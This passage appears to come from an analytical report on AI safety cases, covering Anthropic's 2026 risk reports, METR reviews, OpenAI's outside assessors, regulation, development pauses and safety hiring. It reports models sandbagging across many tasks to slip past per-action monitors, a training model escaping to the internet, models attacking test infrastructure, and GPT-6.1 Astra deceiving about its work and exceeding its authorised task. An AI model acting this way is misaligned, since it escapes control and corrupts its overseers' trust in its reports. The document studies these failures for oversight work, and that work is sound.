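That reasoning is valid if the four pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds, and each piece is three times as likely to turn up if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces lower the probability of misalignment to about 1%. If all four reflect the same underlying fact, they count as one piece, and the probability is 25%. Some overlap seems likely here, because Anthropic learned how its earlier models behaved partly from the same kind of assessment. A blind spot in that method would weaken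 both the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from the current assessment.

#### The safeguards

For Claim 5, Anthropic separates reversible from irreversible harm, and internal from external use. Some protections, such as sandboxes, human review of code, and classifiers that block actions, act before harm occurs. Others rely on reviewing records afterwards, which is of little use if the harm is both quick and permanent.

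The argument treats "diffuse sandbagging" separately. A model that does slightly worse safety research across thousands of tasks may never take an action that looks suspicious, so a monitor that judges one action at a time could miss the sandbagging.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. The online monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about 21,000. A second system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. A safeguards argument also needs the share of harmful actions that both systems miss, which cannot be calculated from counts of what they caught.

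#### The weak points Anthropic names

Anthropic lists four limitations, and each is a defeater for a particular part of the argument. The models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1. Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic thinks, in which case the alignment assessment would deserve less weight. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which bears on Claim 4.

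The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This defers modestly to Claude's judgment, and it is circular, because the assessment is partly about whether Claude can be trusted. The review can still be useful if Claude points out mistakes that people can check, but Claude's approval should carry little weight.

Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low", but when the report came out it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI cyber evaluation, which were direct evidence about Claim 2. Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated that incident, and their findings appear to support the more cautious rating.

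#### A safeguard that was switched off

Another part of the report shows that a safeguards argument can fail without the model doing anything clever. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic let contractors use its models for eleven months with the filters against biological weapons turned off, during which 133 million exchanges took place. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. After discovering it, Anthropic retroactively changed its February verdict on known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to a worse one.

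The contractors were presumably a much less dangerous group than the general public, so the gap may have done no harm. But the February argument had relied on a filter that was not running everywhere. Testing the model or the filter would not have revealed this, so somebody had to check where the company had installed the filter. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for this kind of organisational evidence.

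### How a premise went out of date

The February report could argue that AI was not close to automating Anthropic's research. Claude then led less than 1% of the company's measured AI R&D work, where "led" means that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Business Today reports that the share was 26% by August.

The August report still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence, because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. A test can't show that a model lacks an ability once the model has reached the top of it. The models had not reached the top of another test, which measures how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2.

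As it ran out of tests, Anthropic relied more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research. One of its capability thresholds concerns a doubling of the rate of progress. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

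In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

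The public wording was strictly true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was well below the threshold, when its own estimate could not establish whether it was above or below.

#### METR's measurement of the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how quickly Anthropic was progressing, based on work between August 12 and October 29. METR estimated that by October the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

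The most concrete evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone outside the company who tracks only public models will tend to see the acceleration late.

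METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. METR had found that the February argument left out this possibility.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered with little thought and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computers or colleagues.

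Informed people's forecasts were also too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

This matters for every argument in the August report. METR's review of the R&D section came out 16 weeks after the date the report describes. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 32 weeks. It had finished training two more models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, before the public could read an outside review of what it had written about Model 2.

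#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed.

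Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" and increase the danger.

His reason is serious and will apply to many safety cases, because the most convincing evidence about a frontier model often concerns how the company built it. But withholding the evidence is a bigger problem than usual here. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

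### What METR could see

METR's access varied widely between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from.

| What METR reviewed | Date of review | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other materials |
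| Sabotage report for Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Five redacted passages, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| February 2026 report, on automated R&D | May 2026 | Further non-public materials, some of them from an earlier review |
| August 2026 report, on misalignment | October 2026 | The internal version of the report |
| August 2026 report, on automated R&D | November 2026 | The private version and extensive internal data |

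Reviewers had the least access for the misalignment section of August 2026, which covered the most capable models and made the hardest argument. Someone who reads only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate or complete, so they could not detect a gap like the missing weapons filters. Anthropic could also have vetoed that review, although it made no redactions and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

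Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that the METR employees can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

### Better arguments for a harder claim

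Anthropic's reports have become more rigorous. The August report separates known from unknown misalignment, identifies which protections apply to each, lists weaknesses specific enough to investigate, and corrects an earlier verdict. It is strongest on three of the eight tasks in a full safety case: listing routes to harm, arguing that they are closed, and naming defeaters.

The published risk arguments are weaker on the tasks that connect an argument to a decision. Anthropic was already using the models when it published the report, so the report could not have been the reason for allowing them. Calling the risk "low" does not establish that it is acceptable. The arguments can also go out of date. The pilot at least specified which future models its assessment would cover, but a fixed schedule of reports does not help if a premise fails between reports.

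The evidence has become harder to interpret. Google DeepMind argued that its models were unable to scheme, and judgement was needed mainly to decide whether the tests were easier than real scheming. Anthropic's argument about misalignment now relies mainly on its models being trustworthy, with safeguards as a backup, and uses inability only for covert abilities. Its argument about automated research first relied on tests that models failed, but has moved towards estimates and surveys as models began to pass those tests. The arguments increasingly depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide how strong several weak pieces of evidence are when combined.

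METR has twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research while criticizing how Anthropic presented or supported it. METR accepted the conclusion for Opus 4.6 partly because the public had been using the model for months and nobody had reported it automating an important field. Waiting for such evidence is safe only if the model turns out to be harmless.

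## Who judges a case and whether a weak one stops anything

METR could criticise Anthropic's reports, but it had no power to stop Anthropic from using the models they described. In practice, critics and supporters of safety cases disagree most on this point. A safety case protects the public only if someone independent of the company can reject it and the company must then stop.

### Reviewers inside the companies

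OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Under the company's 2025 framework, the group makes a recommendation and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety and Security Committee sits above management and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can delay a release until a model meets certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report on the committee's reorganisation.

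On paper, the committee can overrule managers who want to launch a product, but it is less clear how often it examines a particular model. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which does not oblige either body to look at every model. The company's September guidelines also let each of three senior leaders veto a training run, but all three work for the company, which wants the run to go ahead.

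Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. Before deploying one, they had to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The policy did not require the trust's consent. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils to review its safety cases.

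Internal reviewers can see confidential evidence and act on it quickly. But they are judging their own employer's work, often while a competitor is about to release something.

### OpenAI's four outside assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let independent assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a research lab that studies AI systems, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the agreements also support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. The main terms, as thezvi quotes and describes them, are these:

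| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | Duration and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records | First phase covers this run only; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
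| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, safety-case documents, some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying the model's internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

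Of the four agreements, only Transluce's explicitly includes safety-case documents. Transluce's job is to judge the tests, but OpenAI still decides whether a model goes ahead. The follow-up in 2027 may reveal more, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect its release decisions. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

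Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they may interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are public. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Each of these limits could be reasonable on its own, but together they let the company steer an assessor away from a problem without asking for a favourable verdict.

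Reviewers need time as well as access. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With four months, Apollo's team should be able to read far more of the evidence themselves.

The rules on publication have improved. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, they gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. Under the new agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a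 finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns only from employees, but it can report a refusal.

An assessor's independence also depends on its financial ties to AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. Goodfire's independence is less clear. thezvi thinks its agreement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

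These assessors can embarrass OpenAI, which gives the company some reason to listen to them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives assessors access closer to an employee's, but their power still comes from what they can publish.

### What law and standards require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their new frontier models and notify the state of serious incidents. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how companies can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both, and the document commits the company to something close to a safety case. OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. It also promises not to deploy a model without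 further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high.

OpenAI sets the acceptable level of risk itself. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but its framework gives no maximum probability for such an event. For models subject to EU law, the company will update its report if it has reason to think the justification has failed, for example after a serious incident. It will also consider an update every six months, but it can skip one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, an exemption that a company releasing better models every few weeks could use often.

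The two laws differ in what happens if the argument is weak. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's act relies on disclosure and fines, and does not require the state's approval before a release.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails, according to thezvi. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need outside approval but its competitors would not.

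Federal guidance is less strict. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. They recommend outside auditors and a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment. But according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the company should start or resume that work once its own leadership is satisfied.

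Four days earlier, AISI had published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will help develop them. AISI cannot enforce these practices. It neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, and it sees them before release only under voluntary agreements. Those agreements looked fragile in the autumn, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Britain's AI minister later said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

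Reviewers also lack an agreed standard for rejecting a case. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards. Such definitions would make it harder for a company to dismiss a rejection as one reviewer's opinion, but the founders would be writing the standards for their own safety cases.

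Dario Amodei has proposed a federal law that would go further, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Companies would assess risks before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

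### Four decisions to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed important work in the second half of 2026. Their stated reasons help show whether written safety cases had much influence on those decisions.

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run for longer to gather more evidence of alignment. It did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early test results on Astra's cyber abilities. The test results mattered because of the company's written rules for Critical models.

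That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after the company introduced new safety and security requirements. OpenAI did not explain how much evidence of alignment was enough to restart it. In the same post, on September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. One of the tests it cited gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about failures it had not yet seen.

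The September pause is the only one of the four in which a written safety case clearly played a part. After a model in training reached the public internet, OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that this was impossible and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, although monitoring did raise an alert. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and attacked the system again.

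The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The incident caused the pause, but the written case probably helped to widen it by showing that the company had been relying on an assumption that was no longer true. This is good evidence that a safety case can help a company decide what to stop, but it also means OpenAI had let the run proceed on a case with a false premise.

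OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of test results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's tests can therefore stop a planned release, but the loss in this case was limited. thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI would find it harder to withhold a dangerous model that users liked.

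Anthropic's leaders delayed pretraining on their own judgement. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company could yet provide. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and that it fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research runs continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

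Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 stock-market filing and listed the effect on its competitiveness as a risk to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, which makes the delay more credible. But outsiders can't tell from the filing what would end the delay. Anthropic has promised to extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. In a published safety case, the company could have specified the level of security required, and outsiders could then have checked whether it reached that level.

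The companies made all four decisions to stop for reasons they found convincing, and they kept the power to decide when to start again. No independent reviewer forced any of these decisions by rejecting a safety case.

### Westover's case against safety-case-based pacing

Safety-case-based pacing would take away some of that power, because a company would have to halt development and could not deploy a model until outside auditors accepted its safety case. Westover thinks this would be the wrong way to slow AI down at present, even if the auditors could assess each deployment perfectly.

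His first reason is that deployment is only one source of danger. Spies might steal a company's training methods and use them to build a harmful model elsewhere, even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. A safety case that covered more than deployment would answer part of this objection. OpenAI wants safety documentation for training runs, and Google DeepMind reviews some internal use. But a case about one model would not normally cover the theft of research ideas that could produce a different one.

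Westover also expects the rule to take effect too late. A company that stops only when a model is nearly too dangerous to deploy has no spare time if stopping takes longer than planned. Governments would have little time to negotiate with one another, and rivals would have little reason to trust a promise to stop in future. A company that slows down now, at a real sacrifice, is more believable. The rule might also discourage companies from releasing models or running risky cyber tests, since either could produce evidence against them. The public would then know less about what the models can do.

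His most serious objection is still that auditors under pressure would approve dangerous models. Without a principled way to judge safety cases, the auditors might also favour some companies over others.

An auditor's approval might mean little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. Good auditors reject 16 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 8 of the safe ones. They approve 76 models, of which 4, or about 5%, are dangerous. Weak auditors reject only 2 dangerous models and no safe ones. They approve 98 models, of which 18, or about 18%, are dangerous. That is only slightly below the original 20%, even though every model on the market now has an approval.

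The 8 safe models that the good auditors rejected illustrate Westover's last objection, that the rule might also pause AI for too long. A hostile country could then build powerful AI first, and people would wait longer for the benefits. This is the opposite of his fear that auditors will approve too much, but both could happen under the same rule if different auditors made different mistakes.

As a stopgap, Westover prefers limits that don't require argument, such as making companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research or capping the computing power they devote to that research. In the longer term, he wants an international ban on building powerful AI until scientists know how to do it safely.

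### The defence of such pacing

The strongest argument for safety-case-based pacing is that it makes a company's speed depend on what it can show about safety. Under a fixed waiting period, a careful company and a careless one wait equally long, and neither can shorten the wait by improving its monitoring. If auditors have to accept a safety case, the quickest way to resume work is to improve the safeguards and the evidence for them. The pause also lasts until the company can show that it has dealt with the problem. A fixed period can end before then, and a model that is dangerous in its fifth month will probably still be dangerous in its seventh unless somebody has fixed it.

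Several of Westover's objections concern how a government might write the rule. The government could require a case before training, include security in its scope, and demand a safety margin large enough to allow for slow reactions. It could also combine the two approaches, with a minimum wait followed by an independent review. Amodei's proposal has elements of both, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend.

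In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they concentrate on preparations that would be useful either way.

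The defence fails if auditors approve cases too easily, however well the government writes the rule. Auditors would need to see the important evidence, be paid the same whether they approve or reject a case, and treat an unproven claim as a reason to reject. OpenAI's November agreements do not meet these conditions, and its release of Astra after testers could not tell whether it was safe shows that a company may go ahead despite doubt. Westover's warning about a stamp of approval is therefore well founded for any scheme that relies on today's arrangements. It is weaker against a licensing system with a strong regulator, but no regulator of AI companies yet has the experience that such a system would need.

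### Whether the cost protects large companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, attacked Amodei's proposals on different grounds. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that if only rich laboratories can afford to follow the rules, they will be able to write them and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold the off switch. Fist and colleagues share some of this concern, and one of their criteria for a good policy is that it should not help a few companies concentrate power.

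Anthropic spent six months on its first sabotage report, which suggests that writing a safety case takes substantial work. A rule limited to frontier developers would not apply to a start-up that builds a video tool on somebody else's model. It would apply to a company trying to join the frontier, which would need a team to write the case and enough money to survive while auditors read it. Such a company would already need a great deal of money to train its model, so the wait might hurt it more than the writing. Unlike an established company, which can sell its existing models during a pause, it may have nothing else to sell.

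Governments could reduce this advantage by publishing templates, paying for assessors and setting deadlines for their decisions. They could also keep the largest developers from controlling the standards. Lowering the standard of proof for newcomers would be a poor remedy, since a catastrophe caused by a small company would be just as bad.

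## What companies are hiring for

By July 2024, four months after Clymer and colleagues published their framework for AI safety cases, Anthropic was advertising for people to write safety cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have since advertised jobs that cover producing evidence, building the argument, coordinating the document, and explaining it to the public.

### Four kinds of work

Anthropic's *Safety Case Specialist (Safety Mitigations)*, which survives as a copy on a job board, comes closest to a post for a safety-case engineer. The specialist would write cases to show that Anthropic's safeguards reduce the risks from models with dangerous capabilities. They would also look for weaknesses in those safeguards, create templates for later cases, and present the findings to the board. Anthropic hoped to borrow from nuclear security, aerospace, self-driving cars and other fields, though it expected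 none of them to be a perfect match. But it treated experience with safety cases or systems safety as a bonus, and its main criteria were more general, such as the ability to break down complex problems and a record of learning technical subjects quickly.

In another 2024 advert, Anthropic sought a second specialist, for capability evaluations. Between them, the two specialists would have covered the inability and safeguards arguments. Neither post was for the trustworthiness argument, which Anthropic now mainly relies on in its case about misalignment.

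Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job, listed on the company's site in January 2026, includes "misalignment-risk safety cases" under one of seven research topics. The researcher would mainly run experiments, such as training models to defeat the company's safety techniques and seeing how well they succeed. Anthropic wants significant experience in software or machine learning and conducts the interviews in Python. It does not ask for a background in safety engineering or require formal certifications.

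OpenAI also advertises for researchers who would produce evidence. Its job listing for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a team that turns real failures into training signals and carries out measurements. A team that does both can correct faults quickly, but a safety case would also need tests that nobody had used to guide training.

OpenAI has advertised for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, to work on the safety of AI that helps build better AI. The researcher would defend models against data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data), build tools to interpret the models' reasoning, and track how far the models have automated OpenAI's own engineering and research, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The last duty addresses a gap, since Anthropic had to rely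 on estimates and staff surveys when it tried to measure the same thing.

Another OpenAI job, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, was closer to building the argument. It was on the team that set targets for the company's safeguards. A threat modeller works out who or what could cause a disaster and by what steps, which corresponds to listing the routes to harm in a safety case.

Some jobs involve coordinating other people's work. Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts* post, which was on a job board in August 2026, is for someone to run the production of risk reports. The person hired would collect contributions from dozens of researchers, resolve disagreements and make sure that the report comes out on time. The job includes editing, and Anthropic wants someone who will push back "when a safety argument doesn't hold together". Experience with safety cases is again only a preference,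 as is the ability to influence people "without direct authority". By May 2026, Anthropic had advertised a similar post for system cards.

The risk-report coordinator should also catch differences between what the company has found internally and what the draft says. For example, an attentive coordinator could have asked why the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up research. They would probably not have caught that the weapons filters were switched off, because nobody at the company had noticed yet.

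OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* role is to coordinate the company's safety reviews. According to a job-board copy of the posting, the duties include tracking risks, safeguards, monitoring plans and decision points from early planning until after launch. These records would resemble the hazard log that Feakins and colleagues recommend.

The fourth kind of work is public explanation. OpenAI's site lists the job of *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* under "Marketing", although it is in the Safety Systems team. The editor is responsible for the narrative of each system card, decides which details matter, and explains the safety measures and the remaining uncertainties. OpenAI wants an exceptional writer who uses AI tools heavily and learns technical subjects quickly. The editor works with researchers, testers, lawyers, product marketers and communications staff.

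| Post | Kind of work | Background sought | Stated influence on decisions | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Case Specialist, Anthropic (2024) | Building the argument | Analytical ability; safety-case experience a bonus | Informs decisions on development and deployment; presents findings to the board | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Alignment Science researcher, Anthropic (2026) | Producing evidence | Software, machine learning or research engineering | Runs experiments that inform the company's safety policy | $315,000–$340,000 |
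| Research Operations Specialist, Anthropic (2026) | Coordinating risk reports | Technical writing and project management; safety-case experience preferred | Can challenge an argument, without direct authority over researchers | $260,000–$310,000 |
| Safety Transparency Editor, OpenAI (2026) | Explaining safety work to the public | Writing and editing | Shapes the public account; no stated say over launches | $220,000–$245,000 |

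The 2024 specialist would have been responsible for a whole argument. In Anthropic's 2026 posts, researchers supply the parts and a coordinator makes them consistent. Consistency is easier to check than soundness, but the sections of a report can all agree and still depend on the same false assumption. Anthropic may well have senior staff who judge the argument as a whole, but neither of its 2026 posts includes that responsibility.

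A job advert records what a company wanted, but the company may change its plans, hire nobody, or give the person it hires different work. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who would make sure that test results informed "launch decisions, policy choices, and safety cases". Nine months later, OpenAI was still calling safety cases an aspiration, so an advert that mentions them is poor evidence that any existed. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had by then disbanded the Preparedness team, shortly after the Hugging Face attack.

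Companies also tend to put the rules on who can veto a launch in internal policies, which applicants don't see. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the team responsible for a training run writes its safety case. Someone hired as a researcher may therefore write one even if the job advert didn't mention it.

### Comparison with established safety engineering

Safety engineers in older industries work to standards that their employers did not write, and people outside the project examine the result. The table compares those arrangements with the four main AI posts.

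| Point of comparison | Practice in other industries | The four AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Named standard | EN 50129 for railways; UL 4600 for self-driving cars | The company's own safety framework |
| Competence requirement | Britain's Ministry of Defence wants evidence that staff in key roles are competent | Analysis, coding or writing; safety-case experience optional or not mentioned |
| Independence from the product team | UL 4600 calls for independent assessment; government inspectors examine nuclear designs | Writers work closely with the teams whose work they describe |
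| Power to withhold approval | Britain's offshore regulator could refuse a safety case; California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | None stated |
| Established template | Two common notations; UL 4600 lists hazards and mistakes to consider | Staff create templates or improve them as they go |

Some of the differences aren't the companies' fault, because frontier AI has no detailed industry standard for a job advert to name, and someone has to write the first templates.

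The comparison on independence and approval can also mislead. An engineer who writes a reactor's safety case normally works for the company designing the reactor, and only a regulator can license it. AI companies cannot supply the missing inspector by changing their job adverts, because an inspector they employed would not be independent.

A government that wanted to hire such inspectors would have to compete with the salaries in the first table. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* notes that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government, which leaves most of the expertise inside the companies.

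Competence is what companies could most easily change by themselves, because experienced safety engineers already exist. OpenAI has advertised for a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* to define and lead the product safety strategy for its robots, which is a conventional engineering job. For the language models that it considers potentially catastrophic, OpenAI has more recently advertised mostly for researchers, programme managers and an editor.

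### Jobs in safety communication

In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the trade publication Marketing Brew reported that AI companies were hiring people to communicate their safety work. OpenAI had advertised for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" in its Intelligence and Investigations team to write retrospectives on the effects of its safety efforts, but later took the advert down. The article also quotes the main duty of the Safety Transparency Editor.

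The article also says that Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, wanted a senior manager to prepare its messages on subjects such as security and copyright. Anthropic had advertised for someone to lead its "GTM narrative" ("go to market") and tell business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI".

These jobs have less in common than the article suggests. Anthropic's is a sales role, and Cohere's is in public affairs. OpenAI's editor has to explain what remains uncertain, which a salesperson would rarely volunteer. Anthropic posted its advert earlier in the year, before the Hugging Face attack, so not all the hiring can be a response to it.

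A safety case has to be comprehensible and compelling as well as valid, so good communication belongs in it. An editor can make an argument comprehensible, and probably more compelling, but can't make it valid. If the argument is bad, a skilled editor may make its faults harder to notice. OpenAI lists its editor post under "Marketing", the department with the most to gain from a reassuring account, though that doesn't prove OpenAI wants faults to be harder to notice.

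### David Robinson's account

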